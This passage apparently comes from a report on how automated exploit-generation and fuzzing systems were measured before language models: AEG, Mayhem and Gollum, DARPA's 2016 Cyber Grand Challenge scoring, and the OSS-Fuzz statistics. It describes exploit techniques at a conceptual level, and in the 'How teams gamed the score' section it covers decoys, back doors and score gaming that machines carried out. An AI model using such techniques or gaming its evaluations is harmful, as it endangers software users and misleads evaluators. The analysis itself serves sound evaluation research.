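The two sums measure different things. The organisers set the $145,000 prize to attract contestants, and it may have been far more or less than the work cost Loki. The $21 was an estimate of computer rental, and left out the salaries of the people who wrote Mayhem's 27,000 lines of code and the research grants that funded the work.

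The targets also differed. Loki had to break into three particular browsers, all up to date, while the Debian study counted an exploit for any program it tested. Testing cost about 10 cents per program ($3,200 for 33,248 programs) and produced only one exploit for every 219 programs. The $21 was therefore an average cost per exploit, and a buyer could not get an exploit for a particular program at that price. With the methods of 2014, no amount of computer time would have produced one for Chrome.

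The average computing time per exploit is also a poor guide to how long the next one will take. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. They found that rediscovering known flaws takes little computing time, but each linear increase in new discoveries needs exponentially more machines. The same pattern probably applies to Mayhem. In the Debian study, a bug took less than two CPU-hours on average, even if Brumley's figure of three CPU-years in total is right. ForAllSecure, the company that Brumley co-founded to develop Mayhem, later ran it on a software library that other fuzzers had already searched heavily. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports just over ten bugs in about 60 hours on an eight-thread workstation, or nearly six hours per bug using the whole machine.

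Brumley's wider argument about scale still holds despite these objections, because no team of people could examine 33,000 programs for 10 cents each. But to compare a machine's price with a person's, testers would have to give both the same list of targets, include the cost of failed attempts and count the labour on both sides.

### Beyond simple overflows

Most of the exploits described so far used overflows on the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps its return addresses. Browser exploits more often involve the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. What sits next to a buffer on the heap depends on what memory the program has already requested and released, so an attacker who wants to use an overflow there usually has to make the program place something worth overwriting, such as the address of a function, right beside the buffer.

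In the AEG paper, Avgerinos and colleagues called heap overflows a "straight-forward extension" of their method. Heelan had correctly argued in 2009 that they were a different problem, because a recording of one crash doesn't contain the information needed to rearrange the heap. In 2016, Heelan found that almost all systems still handled only stack overflows, and none dealt with browsers, operating-system kernels or address randomisation.

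Heelan argued in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that every earlier system, including those in the Cyber Grand Challenge, was limited by the same design. These systems found an input that caused a crash, then tried to turn it into an exploit in one step by changing some of its bytes. A human expert usually discards most of that input and writes something closer to a small program with several stages.

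*Gollum* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2019) presented a system of the same name as the first to write exploits for heap overflows in language interpreters. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, in this case ones written in PHP or Python. Gollum followed the approach that people use to write exploits. It took code that triggered a known overflow and inserted it at every possible line of the interpreter's own test programs, which create many kinds of object on the heap. It then ran the modified programs with a special memory manager that could put any chosen object next to the overflowing buffer.

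This let Gollum work in reverse order. It first assumed a convenient heap layout and checked whether an exploit was possible. If one was, it then searched for code that would produce that layout under the normal memory manager. The search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the attempts that bring the two objects closest together. Gollum used fuzzing rather than symbolic execution throughout, because an interpreter has too many paths to explore symbolically.

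Gollum wrote exploits for ten old flaws that developers had already patched, five of which had no public exploit. The attacker had to be able to run scripts in the interpreter, as people can on services that confine users' code to a sandbox. Gollum needed a user to supply a way around address randomisation. It assumed that the heap was predictable and that the target lacked control-flow integrity, a defence that restricts where a program can jump. Heelan and colleagues said they were still several steps from fully automatic exploits for a target such as Chrome on Windows 10.

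Other researchers built systems to help exploit flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. FUZE, by Wu and colleagues, handled flaws in which the kernel uses memory it has already released. Heelan described its approach as similar to Gollum's. KOOBE followed in 2020 and handled flaws in which the kernel writes past the end of a memory block. Like Gollum, both systems started from known flaws, and they aimed to make exploit writing easier for human experts.

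### How the exploit writers do on the five tests

The
main strength of this work is that it judged exploits by their effect. AEG and Mayhem counted an exploit only if it worked, which usually meant opening a shell. The patch-based study was less strict because its automatic checker could not recognise two of the five attacks, which the researchers confirmed by hand.

The exploit counts for these systems include cases where people helped. People supplied part of the input for six of AEG's 16 exploits, crashing inputs for ten of Mayhem's 29, and the triggering code for all of Gollum's. A fair comparison with a language model would give the model the same help, or count only the cases where the older system had none.

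The choice of tasks is a more serious weakness. Researchers mostly picked programs with known flaws and listed only the ones their system had exploited, so nobody can work out a success rate. AEG could not have memorised a published exploit, as a language model might, but its developers could have tuned it to the examples. The Debian study avoided hand-picked targets by testing every program it could extract from Debian's main collection.

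The few comparisons of these programs were mostly about speed. On eight programs that AEG had exploited, Mayhem was 3.4 times slower, which its developers considered a good result because it worked without source code. The tools were almost never compared with people, and the Pwn2Own comparison doesn't make up for that. During a hacking contest in 2010, the Carnegie Mellon team gave AEG one of the challenges and had an exploit in under a minute, but they first had to convert the program back into source code and correct some errors by hand.

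Some of the researchers treated their results as evidence of danger. Brumley and colleagues argued in 2008 that defenders should, to be safe, assume that anyone with a patch also has an exploit. Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of computers, so an attacker who got a patch early could attack computers that didn't have it yet. They called for a new way of distributing patches. In 2011, Avgerinos and colleagues said that AEG disproved the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to create zero-day exploits. The US Army Research Office helped fund the 2008 work, and DARPA helped fund Mayhem.

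Security researchers were studying what automated attackers could do, with military funding, long before anyone tested a language model's ability to hack. But they mainly wanted to know whether automatic exploitation was possible at all. A few successes could show that it was, so they didn't need a shared test to run repeatedly.

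## What the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge measured

Unlike most research on exploit writing, the Cyber Grand Challenge gave every machine the same unfamiliar programs and had a referee check each attack. But DARPA mainly wanted machines that could defend software, so it combined attack, defence and reliability in one score. That score is a poor guide to which machine was best at attacking, since a machine that did nothing would probably have come third.

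### The qualifier and the final

DARPA held the qualifier on 3 June 2015 and the final on 4 August 2016. Davidson (2017), in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, counts 104 teams at the start, 28 in the qualifier and seven in the final. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, DARPA's name for a machine that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help.

In the qualifier, every system had 24 hours with the same 131 programs. These were small network services written for the contest, each with at least one deliberately planted vulnerability. For each program, a system could submit a patched version and a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Any input that crashed the original program with a memory fault or an illegal instruction counted as a proof, so the 200 As that crash the guest book would have been enough.

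In the final, the seven systems attacked one another for about nine hours. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds. The organisers released 82 challenge sets, each a network service made up of one or more programs, and usually had 15 in play at once. Every system ran its own copy of each service, which it could patch or shield with a network filter, and it could attack its six rivals' copies. According to DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the referee mixed these attacks with thousands of ordinary requests that tested whether each service still worked. It also gave every team's patched programs to its rivals, so they could look for flaws the patches had missed.

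In the final, a PoV had to do more than crash the program. Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, describe two types that counted. In a Type 1 PoV, the attacker and the referee first agreed on two numbers. The attack then had to crash the program with one number in the instruction pointer and the other in a second register, a small store inside the processor. By Davidson's account, the attacker had to control at least 20 bits of each. A random attack would match 20 bits about once in a million tries, and both sets of 20 about once in a trillion. A guest-book attacker would have to put one of the agreed numbers exactly where the return address goes, which is most of what taking control requires.

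A Type 2 PoV leaked secret memory. Each service had a page of random data at a fixed address, and the data changed every time the program started. The attack had to retrieve four consecutive bytes from that page, but it did not have to crash the service. The leak represented the theft of a password or encryption key.

Both events used DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Linux has hundreds of system calls, which programs use to request services from the operating system. DECREE had only seven: stop, send, receive, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random numbers, so programs could not open files. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016) also explains that a DECREE program behaved identically given the same inputs and starting conditions, which makes automated analysis much easier. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*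 (2017), Team Shellphish reports that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible. The team's system, Mechanical Phish, could attack Linux programs only if they used very few system calls.

The services apparently also lacked common defences such as address randomisation and data execution prevention, which Brumley lists among the protections that ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, added when it hardened a program. A successful PoV was therefore much weaker evidence that a system could attack ordinary computers than that it could attack small, unprotected programs.

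### How the scoring worked

Both events used the same basic formula for each service:

score = availability × security × evaluation

"Evaluation" was the organisers' word for offence. They multiplied the three terms so that no system could win by excelling at only one.

A patched program's availability score ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for how many of the referee's tests the program still passed and one for performance. In the qualifier, a system began to lose performance marks when its patch added more than 10% to a program's running time or memory use, and an increase of 100% reduced the mark to zero. Increases in file size counted a quarter as much. For the final, the organisers cut the allowance to 5% and also counted delays from network filters.

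Security worked differently in the two events. The authors of the qualifier's programs supplied reference PoVs for the flaws they had planted. Let *r* be the share of these that a patch blocked, and let *c* be 1 if the patch blocked every rival's PoV and 0 if it didn't. Then:

security = 0 if *r* = 0, and 1 + ½(*r* + *c*) otherwise

The organisers gave the reference PoVs the deciding role because they feared collusion. One team could have registered several fake teams and had them submit PoVs that it already knew how to block. A system that submitted a successful PoV of its own got an evaluation term of 2 rather than 1.

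For the final, the organisers dropped the reference PoVs, which they thought unlikely to work once teams had patched their services. Security was 1 if any rival exploited the service in that round and 2 if none did. Evaluation was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* was the number of rivals the system exploited. The organisers multiplied the combined score by 100, so each service was worth up to 400 points per round.

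Price and colleagues work through four strategies. For the final, they imagine only two teams, one of which does nothing:

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final: this team | Final: idle rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Defence only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Offence only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

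In the qualifier, a machine that broke into all 131 programs and patched none would have scored zero. In the final, attacking without defending could score as well as a balanced strategy, unless the rival spotted the attack in its network traffic and copied it, in which case both teams would score 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

With seven teams competing, an attack could lower the victim's score more than it raised the attacker's. Exploiting one rival's copy of a service raised the attacker's score for that service from 200 to 233 and cut the victim's from 200 to 100. The attacker had to exploit all six rivals' copies to reach 400.

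Patching also lost a team points, because a replaced service scored nothing for one round. Suppose a service is in play for *N* rounds and rivals would exploit an unpatched copy in *k* of them. Leaving it unpatched earns 200*N* − 100*k* points. A perfect patch at the start earns 200*N* − 200, so it raises the team's score only if rivals would have exploited the service in more than two rounds.

### How slow patches cost one team its place

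The security company Trail of Bits entered a system called Cyberdyne, whose result showed how much the availability term could matter. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that Cyberdyne found vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest total in the qualifier, and successfully patched 94. It still finished ninth and missed the final.

Trail of Bits's patches made the programs too slow, and it came last for performance among the top ten teams. The organisers had kept their measuring tools secret to prevent cheating, so the company built its own. These measured a median of 33% extra processor time for its slowest type of patch, but the official figure for its patches was 76%. The company had saved memory by using more processor time, which was the wrong choice. By its own measurements it would have scored 106 points and come second, but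 it scored 21.36.

The maximum score in the qualifier was 524 points, four for each of the 131 programs. If 106 points would have been enough for second place, the actual runner-up scored at most about a fifth of the maximum. But the teams together found flaws in more than 99 of the programs, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate. Finding flaws was evidently easier than fixing them without slowing or breaking the programs.

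### Who won, and who attacked best

Mayhem, which grew out of the Carnegie Mellon exploit-writing system of the same name, won the final and $2 million. The final scores come from Team Shellphish, who also counted each system's flags (successful proofs against rivals) and the number of different services it exploited. The ranks come from Davidson, who helped lead the team behind Xandra.

| System | Points | Availability rank | Security rank | Offence rank | Flags captured | Services exploited |
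|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 187 | 11 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 214 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 402 | 15 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 265 | 6 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 392 | 9 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 210 | 6 |

Davidson's slides rank Mayhem, the tournament's winner, sixth of seven in offence, which is surprising but correct. The offence ranks exactly match the order of flags captured, and the security ranks match Team Shellphish's count of flags lost. However, both rankings cover the whole game, and Mayhem captured no flags after round 49.

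In the first 49 rounds, Mayhem exploited ten services, while no other system exploited more than six. It captured 185 flags, second to Mechanical Phish's 206. It therefore ranked low for the whole game because it stopped working, not because it was bad at attacking.

Flags are also an imperfect measure of attacking skill, because a system could use one exploit to capture flags round after round. Galactica captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem from fewer services. The number of different services a machine exploited is better evidence of how it handles new targets. Mechanical Phish exploited the most, followed by Mayhem. Xandra had 1,280 processor cores and 80% of its computing resources assigned to offence, but it exploited only four services. It came second overall through good defence and availability. By Davidson's count, a rival got past Xandra's defences on only one service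 in one round.

Price and colleagues report that the seven systems together proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. That is 24%, compared with at least 75% of the programs in the qualifier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the services were different and the systems had less time with each one. But the stricter proof requirement probably explains much of the gap. Mechanical Phish found crashes that it classified as exploitable in more than 40 services but produced exploits for only 15. Its builders caused part of that shortfall with a stray line of code that disabled its exploit writer for every service made of several programs.

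The University of Virginia's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge* reports that Xandra found a security problem that DARPA's programmers had not planted and did not know existed.

### A machine that did nothing would have come third

fuzyll (2016), a security blogger who had a small role in an employer's entry before the qualifier, used DARPA's published data to calculate what an idle machine would have scored. The method was simple. For each service in each round, the idle machine got 100 points if any system had successfully attacked any rival's copy, and 200 points if none had. The total was 258,500, which would have put it third, between Xandra and Mechanical Phish, and won $750,000.

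The blogger, fuzyll, gave two caveats. The calculation relied on the organisers' scoring of each round, which fuzyll had not fully audited. Also, some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the service. If so, they would have worked on an idle machine and lowered its score.

Team Shellphish's own estimate reduces the second worry. They assumed that once any system had exploited a service, the idle machine would lose points on that service in every later round. It would then have scored 255,678 points, still just enough for third place. They also doubted that patches had hidden many working attacks, because Mayhem had patched only ten services and so remained exposed on the others.

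fuzyll also assumed perfect availability, and real machines got slightly less even for unpatched services. If the idle machine had scored the 98.24% that Mechanical Phish averaged on new services, its total would have been about 253,950 and it would have come fourth. With the average of any other team, it would have kept third place.

Mayhem had broken down by round 50 and captured no flags from then to the end. By fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it still scored 125,028 points in that period, close to the 125,300 an idle machine would have scored. Only Xandra outscored it over those 46 rounds, by about 1,500 points. Mayhem won because of the lead it had built in the first half.

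Idling did well mainly because most patches lost more points than they saved. Of the 82 challenge sets, 62 were never proven vulnerable, so a team that patched everything lost 200 points on each of them for no benefit. By the estimates in Davidson's slides, Mayhem gained 8,372 points through defence and Xandra gained 1,630, while the other five systems lost points, with Crspy losing the most at 24,690.

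The slides put Mechanical Phish's loss at 12,146 points. Team Shellphish separately calculated that their system would have scored 12,613 more points and come second if it had never patched. They estimate that it would have scored 271,506 and won if it had patched each service only after attacking it. Its exploits would have been the same in all three cases, so its place depended on whether and when it patched. The team had chosen to patch everything because they expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifier.

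Mayhem scored 270,042, but most of that was the idle score, which a machine would have earned by doing nothing. On fuzyll's figures, a perfect machine would have scored 568,800. Mayhem got 3.7% of the way from the idle score to the perfect one, Xandra got 1.1%, and the other five machines finished below the idle score. This comparison is a little harsh, because fuzyll's perfect machine gets full attack points even in the opening round, before any attack could have run.

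fuzyll did not blame the design of the game. DARPA wanted systems that understood a flaw well enough both to prove it and to fix it, and the idle score showed how far the machines were from doing that. This is a fair defence of the contest as a research challenge. As a measurement, though, the final would have been better with the reference PoVs. Price and colleagues themselves concluded that these might have encouraged teams to defend more and given a clearer demonstration of the patching skill seen in the qualifier.

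### How teams gamed the score

The organisers had limited the number of attacks so that no team could flood a rival with traffic. One team found another way to slow rivals down, using PoVs that captured the flag and then put the victim's program into an infinite loop. The loop used up processor time on the victim's computer and could lower the availability of unrelated services there. The organisers did not check whether this changed any scores, but they thought it could have worked because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services with faulty patches.

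Failed attacks carried no penalty, so several teams attacked even when they had no working exploit. This traffic could hide real attacks and waste a rival's time. One team's system guessed the secret bytes at random and was right once, which earned it a flag without any knowledge of the program. At least twice, the same system replaced a working exploit with random guesses that failed. Members of Mayhem's team told Vamosi on the ForAllSecure podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that their system sent crashes it could not exploit in the hope that rivals would waste a round on patching.

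Another team planted a decoy in most of its patched services by adding an obvious buffer overflow and code that checked what kind of processor the program was running on. The program reached the overflow on the systems that rivals typically used for analysis, but never on the contest's own hardware. According to *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018), some rivals abandoned working PoVs to attack the decoy. But the code that controlled the decoy apparently had a bug that crashed the team's services many times, so the team lost availability points.

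Several teams also hid back doors in their patches, in case a rival copied one. No rival did.

One of the contest's main aims was for machines to repair the particular flaw rather than wrap the whole program in generic protection, so the organisers penalised patches that used extra memory or processor time. The programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero. The organisers made the penalty less severe by padding each program with a PDF file and a calculation over its contents, neither of which the program needed. Teams discovered the padding during testing and removed it. This undermined the organisers' aim, because teams could then add generic defences with little or no penalty. Many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

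The decoys and loops required real ingenuity, but it was the teams' ingenuity. The machines carried out tricks that people had thought of beforehand.

### What the organisers learned about scoring

Price and colleagues recommend red-teaming a contest's scoring, which means looking for ways to score highly without doing what the contest is meant to encourage. They advise imagining a team that does nothing, one that only attacks, one that only defends and one that mixes the two. Doing this themselves led them to require qualifier patches to block at least one reference PoV. They also considered an idle team in their analysis of the final, but its rank would depend on how many services the machines could exploit, which nobody knew in advance. A trial run with realistic success rates might have exposed the problem.

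The organisers also wanted reproducible scores, so that replaying a round with the same inputs would give the same result. They fed every program random numbers from a generator with a known starting value. Timing was harder to control. Some services finished so quickly that small delays in the network or the operating system noticeably changed their measured speed. The organisers got repeatable timings only after moving the whole system from Linux to the FreeBSD operating system and tuning it carefully. They advise other organisers not to score elapsed time at all.

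The availability scores still contained some noise. Team Shellphish compared availability in each service's first round, when no team could yet have patched it, so all the scores should have been equal. The averages ranged from 98.24% for their own system to 99.85% for Jima. They calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements could shift the gap between two teams by 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place. Team Shellphish were the unluckiest team, which gave them a reason to complain, but they accept that this noise could not have changed Mayhem's first-place finish.

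Services also interfered with one another. When Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of its other patched services dropped sharply, so it withdrew all its patches. The effect is visible in fuzyll's data, where Mechanical Phish's score falls from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40.

Finally, the organisers regretted hiding the exact performance measure, which they had done to stop teams from gaming it. Teams removed the padding anyway, and some honest competitors, including Trail of Bits, optimised for the wrong thing. Price and colleagues concluded that a penalty can steer competitors only if they know what the referee is measuring.

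### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, against 14 of the world's best human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that any result better than last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem came last with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), had 113,555. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, recalculated these official scores after the event because their system had failed to rerun attacks in later rounds. They noted that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during the contest.

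The organisers had changed their usual game so that a machine could play. In earlier years, teams had their own servers and attacked one another directly. In 2016, the programs ran on DECREE, and teams uploaded their patches and attacks to a central scoring system. As in DARPA's final, patching a program took it offline for a round, and every team could download its rivals' patches.

The DARPA format gives points to services that simply keep running, so part of every score may not reflect hacking skill. Mayhem's score was 63% of PPP's, which therefore doesn't mean it was 63% as skilled. In the all-machine final, the score for doing nothing was 96% of the winner's. If an idle team at DEF CON would have scored 60,000, Mayhem would have earned 12,047 points above that and PPP 53,555, a ratio of 22%. With an idle score of 70,000, the ratio would be under 5%. Even the corrected ratio would depend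 on which services the organisers chose and how well the other teams defended them.

The DEF CON tasks also suited people better than the tasks in the all-machine final did. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Tyler, PPP's captain, who had also worked on Mayhem, recalls about a dozen very hard programs at DEF CON. The all-machine final had used many more, mostly of easy or medium difficulty. A machine's main advantage is that it can work on many programs at once, and a contest with only a dozen gives it little chance to do so.

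Mayhem also had technical problems. DARPA wanted to keep its contest software private, so the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version, which Mayhem's team could not test against properly. The new version swapped the sender and receiver in its records of network traffic. People noticed the mistake and read the records the other way round, but Mayhem could not make sense of them and so lost the chance to learn from rivals' attacks. Alex Rebert, who led its team, spent a night fixing the problem, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes. Its score was therefore affected by both human help and a fault unrelated to hacking.

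The contest compared Mayhem, a machine that had some human help, with human teams that had automated tools. fuzyll points out in *CTF Is Dead Long Live CTF* that people in these contests bring their own automation, unlike human chess players facing a computer. PPP had built a small fuzzing system for the event. One human team brought its machine from DARPA's final and came tenth. Some human teams, including PPP, copied Mayhem's patches, which they trusted not to contain a back door.

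One incident is more informative than the scores. PPP had found a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. They could crash the program with it, but taking control looked so tedious that they had made little progress. Mayhem then used the same flaw against them. Its exploit changed the last byte of a stored address to zero, which made the program restore the wrong values for several variables. This opened the program to a second attack that gave Mayhem control. By the ladder's standard, Mayhem got further than the best human team there, at least on this flaw and on that day.

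Brumley, who was ForAllSecure's chief executive and PPP's faculty mentor, used this incident to explain how people and machines differ. Mayhem could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. He credited machines with precision, brute force and the ability to work on many programs. People were better at abstraction and had intuitions about where to look. They could also invent kinds of attack that nobody had programmed a machine to try, such as timing attacks, in which the attacker works out a secret from how long a program takes to respond.

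In the DARPA contest, Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. Brumley warns that these figures reflect only the method that finally triggered each bug. The symbolic executor often reached a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw, so a fuzzer working alone would not necessarily have found 67% of the bugs.

### A measure of attack, built for defence

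The final is the clearest pre-language-model example of a test that graded the machine alone. The seven systems stood on a stage with no outside network connection, and a robotic arm carried discs of data out to the referee. When Mayhem stopped producing output, its builders could see from its power use that it was still running, but they could not repair it. The DEF CON contest did not grade the machine alone, because Rebert repaired Mayhem during play.

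DARPA's final also checked attacks by their effects and used fixed tasks that the machines had never seen. Some services contained versions of famous old flaws, and Davidson reports that the systems found and patched flaws modelled on Heartbleed and the Slammer worm in under five minutes. The programs around those flaws were new, so a machine could not simply replay an old exploit. DARPA published the material afterwards, so the tasks would no longer count as unseen for a language model tested today.

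All seven systems faced the same services, so the number that each one exploited gives a reasonable ranking of their attacking ability, with the caveat that Mayhem was out of action for half the game. The results don't allow a sound comparison with people. They can't be soundly compared with later years either, because DARPA never held a second Cyber Grand Challenge, and its later AI Cyber Challenge was a different contest. Team Shellphish predicted in 2017 that DARPA wouldn't hold a second one, reasoning that it runs such contests to push research forward and doesn't usually repeat one that has succeeded.

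The contest does worst on whether anyone treated its results as evidence about risk. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, connected it with the agency's founding purpose of preventing technological surprise. But Prabhakar had in mind a machine that finds and fixes flaws quickly, and Walker hoped that automation would give defenders a fair fight. Vamosi says that senior government officials were briefed on the contest, and some of them may have worried about machines that attack. In its own announcement of the results, though, DARPA presented the contest as a first step towards software that could repair itself, and did not treat the 20 broken services as a warning.

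## What the fuzzing industry measures

DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge once, but software developers run fuzzers continuously and record what they find. Google's OSS-Fuzz, the most widely used service of its kind, has tested open-source software for free since 2016. Researchers also compare fuzzers on programs with known flaws. This work has produced far more data than the contest did on machines finding flaws, but hardly any on machines exploiting them.

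### One bug's path through OSS-Fuzz

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) illustrates the service with Issue 20000, a report of a flaw in binutils, which is a set of tools for building and inspecting compiled programs.

Before a fuzzer can test a program, a person must first write a fuzz target, a short function that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the code under test. For the guest book, it would pass them to the code that reads a visitor's message. According to Google's *Architecture*, a project maintainer or an outside volunteer writes the fuzz targets. The number to record at this step is coverage, the share of the project's code that the fuzz targets reach, which Google publishes daily.

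ClusterFuzz, the system that runs the fuzzers, changes inputs at random and keeps any that reach new code. The measure here is the number of inputs it runs, which Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, put at 10 trillion a day across all projects.

In Issue 20000, one of these inputs triggered an unsigned integer overflow, which a sanitizer detected. In this type of fault, a number grows too large for its storage space and wraps round to a small one. The wraparound can be harmless, or it can lead to a buffer overflow if the program uses the number as a position in a buffer. ClusterFuzz records the type of fault and assigns a severity automatically.

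ClusterFuzz next checked that the fault did not match a bug it had already reported. It reduced the input to a smaller one that still caused the fault, and searched older versions of binutils to find when the flaw had appeared. The flaw in Issue 20000 entered the code between 17 and 19 December 2019. These steps turn a set of crashing inputs into a count of bugs, each with a starting date.

ClusterFuzz filed a private report on 10 January 2020, 22 days after the later of those dates. Ding and Le Goues call this interval the time to detect. The developers fixed the flaw, and ClusterFuzz confirmed the fix about 27 hours after the report. This second interval is the time to fix. The report became public 30 days later. Google now publishes a report once ClusterFuzz has verified the fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Since July 2026, some reports have also included an AI-written patch,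 according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). No person or program tries to write an exploit at any point in this process.

### What the totals count

OSS-Fuzz found over 1,000 bugs in its first five months. The latest official total, on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, is 50,000. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) counted more bugs in fewer projects, probably because it included reports that developers had closed without a fix.

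| Date of count | Source | Projects | Bugs | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Chang and colleagues | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 potential vulnerabilities |
| October 2020 | Ding and Le Goues | 316 | 23,907 | 98 with a CVE entry |
| May 2025 | Google | 1,000 | 50,000 | over 13,000 vulnerabilities |
| June 2025 | Shirai and colleagues | 559 | 61,444 | about 23% labelled as vulnerabilities |

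About a quarter of the bugs counted as security flaws in 2017, and the share in the 2026 study is similar. OSS-Fuzz's software assigns that label automatically, along with a severity from S1 (the worst) to S4. These ratings are predictions based on how the program failed, and they don't show that an attack would work. In Java projects, 46% of the bugs were labelled vulnerabilities, nearly all of medium severity. Python projects had a much smaller share of vulnerabilities, but about three-quarters of those got the worst rating.

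Ding and Le Goues sorted their bugs by the harm each type could do. Of these bugs, 52% mainly made programs crash, hang or run out of memory. Another 14% were unsafe reads of memory, which can leak secrets. Only 438 bugs, or 2%, were overflows that wrote outside a buffer, like the one in the guest book. This type of bug is the most likely to let an attacker run code.

Even fewer bugs had an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that many security tools rely on. Ding and Le Goues found entries for 98 bugs, or 0.4%, of which 80 were dangerous memory reads or writes. The other bugs weren't necessarily harmless. The search may have missed some entries, and Ding and Le Goues suggest that many developers don't know why the entries matter or don't want to go through the process of requesting one. Nobody knows how many of the bugs an attacker could have exploited.

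The records are better evidence of speed. Half of the bugs that ClusterFuzz could date were detected within 5 days of entering the code, and half of those that developers fixed were fixed within 5.3 days. Shirai and colleagues found that the median time to detect a bug varied by language, from 2.8 days in Java projects to 26.8 days in Python projects. But they also cite a 2023 study by Keller and colleagues, which put the median life of an OSS-Fuzz bug at 324 days, only about two of them after detection. The gap between 5 days and 324 probably comes from differences in how the researchers decided when a bug began.

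### How researchers grade fuzzers

OSS-Fuzz's bug totals don't measure how good its fuzzers are, because nobody knows which bugs they missed. To grade a fuzzer properly, researchers need programs whose flaws they already know.

One way to get such programs is to plant the flaws. LAVA, a system from 2016, does this automatically, and its best-known set of test programs is LAVA-M. When a fuzzer triggers a planted flaw, the program gives a sign, such as an error message, before it crashes, so the grader knows which flaw the fuzzer found. Researchers have used the Cyber Grand Challenge programs in the same way. The Rode0day contest, which began in 2018, regularly released programs with newly planted flaws, which made it harder for developers to tune their tools to an old set.

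Planted flaws are often too easy to find. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and reports that researchers now regard LAVA-M as flawed and the Cyber Grand Challenge programs as outdated. Magma, a benchmark from 2020, instead uses real flaws, which its developers took from older versions of programs and put into the latest versions.

Google's FuzzBench, also from 2020, runs fuzzers under standard conditions on real programs and mainly compares their coverage. Coverage is easier to measure than bugs, since every program has code to reach even if it has few flaws. It also tends to rise and fall with the number of bugs found. But a fuzzer can run a flawed line many times without triggering the flaw, so coverage is only indirect evidence of how well a fuzzer finds bugs.

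Some researchers measure time to exposure, which is how long a fuzzer takes to first trigger a particular flaw. Suppose two fuzzers each make ten runs on the guest book, and both eventually trigger the overflow. If one takes a median of two hours and the other takes six, the first is better at finding that flaw. This measure is most common for fuzzers that aim at a chosen part of a program.

In the 2024 review, 61% of the papers used no shared benchmark, 17% used LAVA-M, 10% used FuzzBench and 4% used Magma. Researchers mostly picked their own programs. The 150 papers tested 753 different targets, and 576 of these appeared in only one paper, so most of the results are hard to compare.

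### Faults in the grading

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the experiments in every one. They then ran more than 50,000 CPU-hours of experiments to check whether such problems could lead to wrong conclusions. Their main test compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, a modified version meant to improve on it.

Luck could easily decide which fuzzer won a comparison. On a program called nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs each, though, the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. More than half of the 32 papers did not report how many runs they were based on, and Klees and colleagues assumed it was only one.

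The starting input and the running time also affected the results. AFLFast had its big lead on nm when both fuzzers started with an empty file. When they started with a small valid program, AFLFast found 24 crashing inputs and AFL found 23. With a third choice of starting files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL led 14 to eight after 24 hours.

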